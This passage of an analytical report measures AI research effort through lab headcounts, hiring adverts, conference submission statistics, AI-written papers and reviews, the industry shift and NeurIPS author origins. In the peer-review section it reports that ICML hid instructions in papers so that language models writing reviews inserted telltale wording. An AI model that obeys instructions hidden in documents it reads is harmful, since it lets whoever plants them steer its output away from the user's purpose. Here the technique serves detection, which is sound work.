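Epoch AI cautions against comparing the totals directly. OpenAI's total includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, but people in these roles at Google often work outside Google DeepMind. For instance, Google's existing sales organisation distributes its Gemini models. Some Google employees who work on AI research or AI products also belong to other divisions. Outsourcing affects the totals too. In early 2026, xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data work, such as labelling, which its rivals mostly contract out.

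In autumn 2025 Anthropic had about 2,000 people, and OpenAI had about 3,100 if it grew steadily. At their recent rates, the two together would grow 2.3-fold in a year. Including Google DeepMind, an older lab with 6,700 people and slower growth, lowers the factor to 1.8.

AI developers at Meta and Alibaba are harder to count because they make up a small part of a very large workforce, so company totals can't be used to estimate their number. Epoch AI has not covered Alibaba because it lacks data. Estimates of the size of Meta's AI division in 2025 were lower than those for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but there were too few to establish a trend. The same was true of xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

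Job adverts give a rough idea of what the Chinese labs are doing. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examined open roles at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. DeepSeek had only 47. OpenAI had about 700 open roles in March 2026, or one for every six or seven employees. At that ratio, DeepSeek would have about 300 staff, but this is little more than a guess, because a company that is hiring slowly has fewer vacancies for its size.

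Even a complete count of these six companies would miss part of the Chinese effort. Wu and colleagues mention that Meituan, best known for food delivery, has built its own 560-billion-parameter language model. They add that companies outside the AI industry build their own models more often in China than elsewhere.

The same data on experience also help show how much of the labs' growth adds people to the field. US labs ask for an average of 5.5 years of previous work for technical jobs, while Chinese labs ask for 1.6. Among adverts that specify a number, the averages are 5.5 and 3.4. Nearly 20 per cent of the Chinese labs' open engineering roles are for university recruits. A new graduate who joins DeepSeek adds to the world total, whereas an experienced engineer who leaves Google for Anthropic adds only to Anthropic's headcount. Growth at the US labs therefore probably includes a lot of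 movement between employers, although someone who moves from ordinary software work into AI does add to the research effort.

### Why research staff may have grown more slowly

Growth in total headcount may also exaggerate the growth of research effort, because AI companies that find customers hire people to serve them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been hiring salespeople very quickly, which may have reduced the share of their staff who are researchers.

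In September 2025, Anthropic planned to triple its international workforce and expand its applied AI team fivefold within the year, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Its total staff was growing 2.7-fold. OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 employees includes hiring in research, engineering and product development as well as sales, but Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the plan to a push to sell AI products to businesses.

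*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It classifies the roles open on the labs' hiring pages in early March 2026, using "go-to-market" for sales and related jobs, including those of engineers who help customers adopt AI.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
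| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

At OpenAI, 21 roles related to chip design made up 3 per cent of job listings, so there were around 700 listings in total. On that total, about 50 open roles were in research and nearly 200 were in go-to-market.

These percentages describe vacancies, and existing staff may be divided quite differently. Denain and Hutcheson point out that an advert for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten or none. A count taken on one day also underrepresents jobs that fill quickly. If a research job at Anthropic stayed open for 20 days and any other job for 60, research would account for 29 per cent of the jobs Anthropic fills, despite being 12 per cent of those open on a given day. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of both companies' postings,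 which could be used to estimate how long each kind of job stays open.

It is also unclear who counts as a researcher. Anthropic has been recruiting people to build the simulated environments in which models practise tasks, and OpenAI has been recruiting chip engineers. Both groups may fall outside a narrow definition of a researcher, but the first works directly on improving models. Bloom and colleagues start from R&D spending, so they would include the cost of such staff. An analyst who leaves them out will understate research effort.

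A short calculation shows how much the split matters. Let s be the share of researchers among the original staff, h their share among the people added since, and G the factor by which total staff has grown. The number of researchers has then grown by a factor of

1 + (h/s) × (G − 1)

G is 5.64 for Anthropic from the end of 2024 to September 2026. The shares below are assumptions, except for the 12 per cent, which comes from the adverts.

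| Researchers among original staff | Researchers among added staff | Researchers in September 2026 | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2,650 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 25% | 1,560 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 12% | 990 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 12% | 760 | 2.0 |

How fast the number of researchers grew depends on their share of the original staff as well as their share of the staff added since. If half of the original 940 employees were researchers and 12 per cent of the people added since then are, the number of researchers grew 1.5-fold a year while total staff grew 2.7-fold. If only a quarter of the original employees were researchers, the same hiring means their number grew 2.0-fold a year, because it started lower.

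Uncertainty about who does research can more than double the estimated return to research, r, even before any correction for compute. If Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency triples every year, its logarithmic growth rate is 1.10. Dividing that by 0.99, the growth rate of total staff, gives an r of 1.1, while dividing it by 0.43, the growth rate of researchers in the third row, gives 2.6.

A reasonable range for the growth rate of Anthropic's research staff is 1.5 to 2.7, though the company's sales hiring makes the upper end unlikely. OpenAI's research staff probably also grew more slowly than its total staff, since only 7 per cent of its open roles were in research. Until the labs publish how many researchers they employ, an r calculated from total headcount is therefore best treated as a lower estimate. The table compares the definitions.

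| Whom to count | Latest total | Growth | Main error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff at frontier labs | No reliable total; perhaps 800 to 2,700 at Anthropic | Perhaps 1.5- to 2.7-fold a year at Anthropic | The research share is an assumption | Estimating returns to the labs' own research |
| All staff at frontier labs | Anthropic 5,300 (September 2026); OpenAI about 4,500 (March 2026) | 2.7-fold a year at Anthropic; 2.1-fold at OpenAI | Includes sales and support staff | Setting a likely upper limit on growth in lab researchers |
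| Published authors | No agreed total | Depends on venues and name matching | Misses people who do not publish | Comparing countries and following academic research |
| People in AI development jobs | About 519,000 in the US (March 2026) | No rate for workers; postings in 2025 were four times their average in other years | Includes people who deploy existing models | Planning training and education |
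| Everyone with AI skills | Substantially more than 519,000 in the US | No consistent rate | Includes people who only use AI tools | Following the spread of AI skills |

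## Counting AI papers and conference submissions

Papers are easier to count than people because machine learning researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences, whose organisers usually announce how many papers they received and accepted. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR focus on machine learning, while AAAI covers AI more broadly. Authors submit a finished paper, other researchers review it, and the programme chairs typically accept a fifth to a third of submissions.

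### How fast the counts double

NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290. In 2015, it received 1,838 and accepted 403, according to Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics.

Submissions grew by a factor of 11.7 over ten years, a logarithmic growth rate of ln(11.7)/10 = 0.246 a year. At that rate, they doubled every ln(2)/0.246 = 2.8 years.

This method uses only the first and last years, so an unusual count in either would distort the result. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all eleven annual counts gives a growth rate of 0.233 per year and a doubling time of 3.0 years. Neither figure describes the whole decade well, because growth slowed. Submissions doubled every 2.1 years between 2015 and 2020, but over the next five years they grew at a rate that would double them every 4.2 years.

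The other conferences have grown faster recently. ICML (2026) received 24,661 submissions and accepted 6,552, about double the 12,107 submissions and 3,260 acceptances that Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics* lists for 2025. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 acceptances. The earlier ICLR figures below come from a forum post by root (2025), *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, whose early count for 2026 was within 2 per cent of the official one. The starting figure for AAAI comes from Synced's *AAAI 2021 Announces Paper Totals* (2020).

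| Series | First count | Last count | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS submissions, 2015–2025 | 1,838 | 21,575 | 2.8 years |
| NeurIPS acceptances, 2015–2025 | 403 | 5,290 | 2.7 years |
| NeurIPS attendance, 2015–2025 | 3,852 | 26,382 | 3.6 years |
| ICLR submissions, 2023–2026 | 4,955 | 19,525 | 1.5 years |
| ICLR acceptances, 2023–2026 | 1,575 | 5,355 | 1.7 years |
| ICML submissions, 2024–2026 | 9,653 | 24,661 | 1.5 years |
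| AAAI submissions, 2021–2026 | 9,034 | about 29,000 | 3.0 years |

The NeurIPS (2026) home page gives no submission total, so the series of submission counts ends in 2025. The conference said it received 477 workshop proposals for 2026, which it called a significant increase (NeurIPS, 2026).

Attendance is the weakest of these measures. NeurIPS went online in 2020 and drew 22,823 people, so growth measured from that year is only 16 per cent over five years. ICML sold out of in-person places for the first time in 2026, so its attendance partly reflects the size of the venue.

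### Effort or output

A count of papers can measure research effort, because each paper takes months of work, or research output, because each paper reports a result. Choosing one interpretation over the other can reverse the conclusion about whether research is becoming less productive.

Suppose submissions double in a year while the number of researchers stays the same and algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at its usual rate. An analyst who treats papers as effort will conclude that research productivity has halved, because twice the work produced the same progress, while one who treats them as output will conclude that it has doubled, because the same number of researchers wrote twice as many papers.

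Bloom and colleagues counted medical publications as research effort, while universities that judge staff by their publications treat them as output. For AI, it is usually better to treat papers as effort, because algorithmic efficiency already measures output and a paper count weights trivial and major papers equally. Castellacci and colleagues cite Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), who describe a "production-progress gap" in science generally. Over the past century, the number of publications grew by orders of magnitude, while measures of breakthroughs and disruption flattened.

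The number of papers is a good measure of research effort only if the work behind each paper stays constant and the researchers publish. The count excludes companies' unpublished work. The estimated return to research, r, also depends on the choice of conference. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, r is 4.5 using the growth rate of NeurIPS submissions since 2015 and 2.4 using the growth rate of ICLR submissions since 2023.

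### Why submissions can grow faster than research

Researchers can send a rejected paper to another conference. These resubmissions distort the doubling time only if their share of the total changes, which could easily happen. Suppose conferences accept a quarter of submissions and researchers resubmit half the rejected papers. Each new paper then leads to 1/(1 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 1.6 submissions on average. If they resubmit four fifths, the average is 2.5, so conferences receive 56 per cent more submissions without any additional research. ICLR rejected 8,408 papers after review in 2026, and authors withdrew another 5,042. The combined total is more than half the number of submissions ICML received that year, and some were surely the same papers.

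Counting accepted papers avoids most of this duplication, because a paper normally appears at only one conference. But chairs tend to accept a fairly steady share of submissions. NeurIPS accepted about 25 per cent in both 2013 and 2025, although submissions grew 15-fold over that period. So if resubmissions or weak papers increase the number of submissions, the number of accepted papers rises too.

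Larger teams distort the count in the opposite direction, since each paper then represents more work. Correcting for team size is hard because some co-authors contribute very little. The chairs of ICLR "find it difficult to imagine" how one person could contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, yet a few authors (under 0.2 per cent) were listed on more than 20 in 2026.

Employers and funders treat acceptance at a leading conference as a sign of ability, and the ICLR chairs write that competition for jobs pushes both new and established researchers to submit more. A researcher under this pressure may split one project into three papers, which triples the count for the same work.

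The ICLR chairs attribute much of the recent rise in submissions to papers with no author qualified to review. These made up about 20 per cent of ICLR submissions in 2026, or roughly 3,900 papers. Total submissions rose by about 7,850 that year, so these papers would explain only about half of the increase even if there had been none in 2025. Those that were reviewed were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, but the chairs describe many as excellent.

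What counts as AI research has also changed. More physicists and biologists now use machine learning, and their papers may be counted as AI research even when they contribute nothing to AI methods. By root's count, 462 submissions to ICLR 2026 were about applications in physics and other sciences. The problem is worse for totals drawn from the whole scientific literature, such as those in Stanford University's annual AI Index, because they depend on which papers a classifier labels as AI. Counts from preprint servers such as arXiv have a similar problem, since authors choose the subject categories for their own papers.

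Growth also differs greatly between topics. Kommersant's *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on ICLR, puts the number of accepted papers directly about large language models at no more than 100 in 2023 and 851 in 2026. That number doubled about once a year, while the total number of accepted papers doubled every 1.7 years. An analyst measuring progress in language models should therefore compare it with the faster rate. Sorting papers by topic is difficult, though, because over 70 per cent of the 2026 submissions on reinforcement learning, alignment and safety also involved language models, according to root.

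### Papers written with language models

Language models weaken the link between papers and effort more directly, because they can write a plausible paper much faster than a person can. The best evidence on how often they write papers comes from the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), which publishes arguments about the field. Its chairs required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for minor changes such as copy-editing.

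They enforced the rule with a commercial detector called Pangram. It divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged. A score of 100 per cent means that Pangram flagged every passage, though people may still have written some of the words.

Of 969 submissions, 273 (28 per cent) scored 100 per cent, compared with 8 per cent of the previous year's papers. As a control, the chairs tested 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before the release of ChatGPT, and none reached 50 per cent.

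A long passage may contain only a little AI text, so the chairs repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90 per cent fell from 43 to 13 per cent. The chairs then combined the stricter scores with other evidence.

| Score | Additional evidence | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None required | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another rejected submission | Rejected | 79 |
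| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors could show they had followed the rule | 123 |

The chairs rejected 178 papers, or 18 per cent, without an ordinary right of appeal. For the other 123, authors could submit a version history showing that they had developed the content before AI edited it and had checked the result afterwards.

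The chairs acknowledge that they often cannot tell authors who used AI heavily but responsibly from those who broke the rule. They tested the detector on different uses of AI with only ten samples of text, and it flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permitted ones. In another test, the 90 per cent threshold caught only seven of ten papers written by ChatGPT, so it probably missed some AI-written submissions. The risk of false accusations seems low, but the evidence for that comes from a small test.

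Position papers are also unusual. In the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, only 2 per cent of sampled papers scored 100 per cent in 2026. But the share scoring at least 50 per cent rose from 6 to 44 per cent in a year, so partial use of AI spread quickly there too.

A paper containing AI-written text may not be an additional paper, because its author might have written it more slowly without help. Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, estimated that more than half the text was AI-written in 9 per cent of ICLR 2026 submissions. Without these, submissions would still have grown by about 52 per cent in a year instead of 67. The ICLR chairs also point out that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could do much of the work. But a text detector cannot measure how much time AI saved on coding and experiments.

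Evidence from other sciences suggests that the gain in output can be large. Castellacci and colleagues report that Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints and found that output per researcher rose by 24 to 89 per cent, depending on the field and the author's background. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex language, which used to be a sign of a stronger manuscript, had become a sign of a weaker one.

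Hao and colleagues (2026) report a larger figure. They analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists, as research moved towards areas with plentiful data.

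Prolific scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI, so the comparison does not show that AI tripled anyone's output. The study also does not cover AI research itself, but if the same pattern holds there, the number of papers will grow faster than the variety of ideas researchers try, and more researchers will duplicate each other's work.

### Peer review under the load

Each submission needs several reviewers, and newcomers submit papers before they have the experience to review others' work. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people to review its 2026 workshop proposals and recruited 353. The organisers of ICML write that the supply of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. They add that unreliable scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers, hoping to get lucky, which further increases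 the reviewing load.

Some reviewers have used language models to write their reviews. Pangram classified 21 per cent of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. ICML caught offenders by hiding instructions in the papers it sent out, which caused language models to insert telltale wording into their reviews. It rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because their authors had broken the rules on AI when reviewing other people's work (Library Learning Space, 2026). AAAI, by contrast, is providing one AI-generated review for each main-track paper at its 2027 conference, though this review does not count towards the decision.

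When reviewing becomes less reliable, acceptance becomes a worse measure of quality, but the acceptance rate can stay the same. Suppose a quarter of submissions are strong. If reviewers accept 70 per cent of the strong papers and 10 per cent of the weak ones, they accept 25 per cent overall, and 70 per cent of the accepted papers are strong. If reviewing deteriorates so that they accept only half of the strong papers and a sixth of the weak ones, the acceptance rate is still 25 per cent, but only half of the accepted papers are strong.

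NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) expresses optimism that decisions matched the standards of earlier years, citing a similar acceptance rate and general agreement between decisions and reviewers' impressions. Neither fact shows that the reviewers were right. A better test would have separate groups of reviewers judge the same papers and measure how often they agree.

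Acceptance rates are also hard to compare because conferences can choose different denominators. ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate was 27.4 per cent of all valid submissions, including withdrawn papers, but 39 per cent of papers that received a final decision.

For 2027, ICLR has limited each author to 20 submissions. Authors who have never published at a major conference in the field may submit only one paper, unless a co-author is a qualified reviewer. The limits may reduce reviewers' workload, but they also make the 2027 submission count not comparable with earlier years, since a fall could reflect the new rules rather than a decline in research effort.

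## The move of AI research from universities to companies

Counts of papers and authors leave out the research that companies keep to themselves. These counts have become less complete as AI research has moved from universities to companies.

### Four ways to measure the move

Much of the historical data comes from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which MIT Sloan has summarised. The table combines their figures with newer ones.

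| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who take industry jobs, US and Canada | 21% (2004) | 65% (2024) |
| AI professors who leave fully or partly for industry, North America | 1 (2004) | 40 (2018) |
| Computing professors' departures that are to non-academic jobs, US and Canada | – | 7.5% (2025) |
| Largest AI models that come from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
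| Notable AI models that come from industry | – | over 90% (2025) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

The share of new AI PhDs going into industry had reached almost 70 per cent by 2020. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, it peaked at 77 per cent in 2022 and then fell to 65 per cent in 2024. Over those two years, the number entering industry rose only from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

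The dip in industry's share of new PhDs may already be over. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports the latest results of the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. Industry's share of new US PhDs in all areas of computing fell from 63.1 per cent in 2022 to 54.8 per cent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 per cent in 2025.

Small changes in these percentages mean little, because departments often lose track of their graduates. Of 2,093 people who received US computing PhDs in 2025, 935 were known to have gone into industry, but the departments did not know what 578 others were doing, so the true industry share could be from 45 to 72 per cent. Some departments also do not take part in the survey. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts its average response rate at 73 per cent of US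 institutions.

Half of the new PhDs that computing departments hired in 2025 became postdoctoral researchers, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. These posts are usually temporary, so some of these researchers will join companies later.

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) is the main historical source on professors' moves to companies. Using LinkedIn profiles, Gofman and Jin identified 211 AI professors at North American universities who moved between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded start-ups. The departing professors also became more prominent. At universities that lost someone, they accounted for about 5 per cent of citations to AI faculty between 2005 and 2011, but almost 19 per cent by 2018. The true number of departures was probably higher, because the profiles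 covered an average of only 71 per cent of AI professors at the four universities that Gofman and Jin checked.

The Taulbee Survey suggests a much smaller outflow today. Departments reported losing 267 faculty members in 2025, of whom 105 retired, 101 moved to other universities and only 20 took non-academic jobs. They also hired 55 people from industry. But these figures cover all of computing, and AI specialists may leave more often than their colleagues. They can also omit professors who work for a company while keeping a university post, as a third of those in Gofman and Jin's sample did.

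Industry's lead is clearest in the models, where its share is above 90 per cent by two measures. The series in *Science* covers the ten largest models of each period, while the 2025 figure, which United Nations University reports from the AI Index, covers a wider group of notable models. Yet in 2020, 62 per cent of papers at leading conferences had no industry co-author. An analyst who measures effort by counting conference papers and progress by testing the best models is therefore largely comparing the work of two different groups.

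### Why researchers moved

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, sold Google a start-up that had grown out of his university lab, and he joined the company with two of his graduate students. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* treats this as the beginning of a wider shift towards large technology firms, which could offer researchers more compute, higher pay and more data.

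The most direct evidence is on compute. Ahmed and colleagues found that in 2021, image-recognition models from industry were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, measured by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. On Canada's national computing platform for academics, demand for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most often used for AI, rose 25-fold from 2013, and the platform could meet only 20 per cent of it in recent years. The true shortage could be smaller, because some applicants may ask for more than they need, expecting to receive only part of their request.

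To close the gap, universities would need specialist engineers as well as more chips. Researchers training a large model have to split the work across many processors that constantly exchange data, and when hardware fails, engineers often have to fix the problem by hand. Companies employ specialists for this, but many university groups have none.

Public funding for AI is small compared with company spending. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, the same amount Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

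Most of the evidence on pay comes from a few famous researchers who were in high demand, so it is unclear how much a typical researcher gained by moving. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a non-profit. Professors could also make money by founding companies. According to Gofman and Jin, AI professors' start-ups raised $23 million on average in less than two years, and other companies bought a fifth of them.

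Universities have trouble competing for staff. When computing departments failed to fill a post in 2025, the most common reason, in 46 per cent of cases, was that candidates turned down their offers. Some of these candidates may have chosen another university rather than a company, though.

Data is the least tested explanation for why researchers moved to companies. Companies collect large datasets from their users, and academics rarely have access to anything similar. But companies also offered better pay and more compute, so it is hard to tell how many researchers would have moved for the data alone.

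### What happened after researchers left

Gofman and Jin also studied how professors' departures affected students, using a sample of 504 AI start-up founders who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018. For each university and graduation year, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left in the preceding years and tested whether fewer founders graduated when that share was higher. They allowed for changes common to all universities and compared each university with itself over time, so permanent advantages such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley should not affect the result.

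Departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated had the clearest effect. When these departures were one standard deviation higher, nearly 5 per cent fewer graduates founded AI start-ups, and those start-ups raised 20 per cent less early funding, a drop of $1.66 million. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin conclude that students lost most when they arrived after a professor had left and so never learned from them.

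The study found no similar decline in other information technology start-ups, which makes it less likely that the affected universities were getting worse overall. But the effect is small in absolute terms. The average university produced only 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5 per cent fall means about one fewer founder every 30 years. The study also measures start-ups, which are at best an indirect sign of how much students could have contributed to research.

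Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, matched researchers who moved to companies with similar researchers who stayed in academia. They estimated the effect of moving by subtracting the change in stayers' citations from the change in movers' citations, a method called difference-in-differences. They found that movers' citation impact rose at first and then declined. Their later paper, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after the move.

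Company jobs may leave less room for original work, but there are other possible explanations. The people who move are unusual, which makes it hard to find similar people who stayed. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* reports a model estimate, based on nearly seven million papers, that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Some may have left just after an exceptional success that they would not have repeated at a university either.

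Companies also publish only a selection of their researchers' work. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that industry authors write fewer papers a year than academics but receive about twice as many citations per paper. This suggests that companies choose carefully what to publish. If they withhold more of a researcher's best work over time, the researcher's work will seem to be getting worse even if it is improving.

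### Whether the move helps or harms research

Critics of the move worry most about which questions researchers study. Klinger and colleagues found that AI researchers in companies specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute. They do less work on other methods, on ethics and on applications in areas such as health. If progress in deep learning slowed, the field would have fewer alternatives. The Schneier on Security essay adds that universities provide independent criticism and research driven by curiosity instead of profit. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* warns that concentration could weaken competition in research itself.

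Secrecy also directly reduces research productivity, because labs that cannot read about each other's failures will repeat them. This duplication lowers λ in the idea production function.

Defenders of the move can point out that AI has no clear division between basic research in universities and applied research in companies. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and companies used it in products almost immediately. A researcher at a company can test an idea at the scale where it will be used. A method that cuts compute by a tenth also saves far more on a frontier model than on a small academic one. Companies have shared some of the benefits with universities, including the free software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow.

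*Who is leading in AI* (2023) reports that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others. Companies recruit people who are already highly cited, which may explain part of the difference.

Defenders of the move to companies have the better argument about the efficiency of large models, since few universities can run the necessary experiments. Critics are more convincing when they argue that the move reduces the variety of ideas, a harm that might not appear for years. Progress could therefore speed up on the usual measures while the field becomes more vulnerable to a dead end. Universities still attract researchers, however, as the recent rise in new PhDs taking academic jobs shows.

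### How unpublished research distorts productivity

Companies have also become more secretive about their models. According to United Nations University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. In 2025, the press reported limits on what Google DeepMind researchers could publish.

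The move to companies can make research productivity seem to fall even if secrecy doesn't increase. Suppose a field always has 1,000 equally productive researchers, and its technology grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.60 a year. At first 200 of them work for companies, and ten years later 700 do. Throughout, universities publish all their progress and companies publish half of theirs.

In the first year, 90 per cent of the progress appears in papers, which gives a measured growth rate of 0.54. Ten years later, only 65 per cent appears in papers, and the measured rate is 0.39. An analyst who knows the true number of researchers but measures progress from papers will conclude that productivity has fallen by 28 per cent, although only the researchers' employers have changed.

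The result changes if the analyst also misses some of the researchers. The table gives measured productivity as the growth rate per 1,000 researchers counted. The true figure is always 0.60.

| Company progress missed | Company researchers missed | Measured at first | Measured ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Half | None | 0.54 | 0.39 | −28% |
| Half | Half | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
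| Four fifths | Half | 0.56 | 0.41 | −27% |
| One fifth | Four fifths | 0.69 | 1.17 | +71% |

In every row, measured productivity equals

true productivity × (share of progress counted ÷ share of researchers counted)

Undercounts of researchers and results cancel out only if the analyst misses the same share of each. An analyst who compares company headcounts with published results will tend to find a false decline in productivity, because the headcounts include researchers whose results stay secret. Comparing author lists with the performance of released models tends to produce a false improvement instead.

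Released models are still a better guide to progress than papers, since outsiders can test a model without knowing how its developer trained it. But to calculate algorithmic efficiency, they also need to know the training compute, which analysts have to estimate when companies don't disclose it. Suppose efficiency has tripled in a year, but an analyst's estimate of the new model's training compute is twice the true amount. Efficiency then seems to have risen only 1.5-fold, a logarithmic growth rate of 0.41 instead of 1.10, and research productivity for that year looks 63 per cent lower than it was. If the analyst overestimates the next model's compute by the same factor, the measured growth rate is accurate again, so a single year's fall in measured productivity may be due only to an error in estimating compute.

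## Which countries train and employ AI researchers

More researchers who publish at NeurIPS now work in China than in the United States, a reversal since 2022. The main evidence is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the think tank Carnegie China. Its figures also affect estimates of research productivity, because the number of researchers has grown much faster in China than in the United States.

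### How the Carnegie study traced researchers

Ma and Yang treat everyone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS as an elite AI researcher. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 people. The paper count probably includes the conference's smaller tracks. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these researchers, or 40 per cent, from first degree to current employer. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), the career histories come from OpenReview, the website where authors submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own education and jobs. AI tools processed the records, and people checked the results.

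The study defines a researcher's origin as the country where they earned their first degree, regardless of nationality. A Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from a university in California counts as American in origin. According to Hindustan Times, the study uses researchers' workplaces from the year after the conference, so the 2025 figures describe jobs held in 2026.

Ma and Yang say they kept the method of an earlier project by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* counts Hong Kong as part of China and records both where people work and where their employer is headquartered. MacroPolo's random sample for 2022 had 867 authors, whereas the Carnegie study's 2022 figures are based on 3,153.

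### Growth in both countries

The table combines the study's figures with further detail from Hindustan Times and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Different NeurIPS authors | 9,617 | 25,677 |
| Authors traced | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| First degree in China | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| First degree in the United States | 19.8% | 13.3% |
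| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Chinese-trained researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| American-trained researchers who work in the United States | about 90% | 89% |

China gained about equally from training more researchers and from keeping a larger proportion of them. About 97 per cent of the researchers working in China took their first degree there, so its share of all researchers is roughly its share of first degrees multiplied by the proportion who stay. That product rose from 0.463 × 0.57, or 26 per cent, to 0.574 × 0.69, or 40 per cent. The change in first degrees alone would have raised it to 33 per cent, and the change in retention alone to 32 per cent.

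The United States depends far more on researchers who trained abroad. Only 34 per cent of the roughly 3,500 traced researchers working there took their first degree in the US. The share with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025, even though a larger proportion of Chinese graduates stayed in China.

If the traced authors are typical of all NeurIPS authors, the number working in the United States rose from about 4,460 to 8,780, even though the country's share fell. The number in China rose from about 2,610 to 10,420. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.23 a year for the United States, 0.46 for China and 0.33 for the world.

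These rates lead to very different estimates of the return to research, r. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, r is about 3.4 using all NeurIPS authors, almost 5 using only those in the United States, and 2.4 using only those in China. The worldwide count is usually best because labs in any country can use a published method, so an analyst who counts only American researchers will overestimate r.

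Ma and Yang also report that, as of 2025, the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. Each figure is the number of traced researchers who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, so it includes people who moved decades ago. They found 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for every American-trained one in China, down from 46 in 2022. Migration between the two countries therefore still runs mostly from China to the United States, although China employs more researchers.

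South Korea kept 77 per cent of the researchers it trained, and its university KAIST rose from 15th to third in the study's ranking of institutions. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th. Europe kept 60 per cent of its researchers and became slightly more attractive as a place to work, but ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking.

India kept only 10 per cent of the 411 traced researchers who took their first degree there. Its share of authors' first degrees fell from 6.2 to 4 per cent, but the number of authors grew so much that the number trained in India probably rose by about 70 per cent.

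### Why other counts differ

The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and found smaller shares for both leading countries. Digital Science, a research data company, counts active AI researchers across the field and finds a much larger Chinese lead.

| Source | People counted | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
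| Carnegie | NeurIPS 2025 authors with traceable careers | 41% | 34% | 1.2 |
| The Economist | Authors of 600 random NeurIPS 2025 papers | 37% | 32% | 1.2 |
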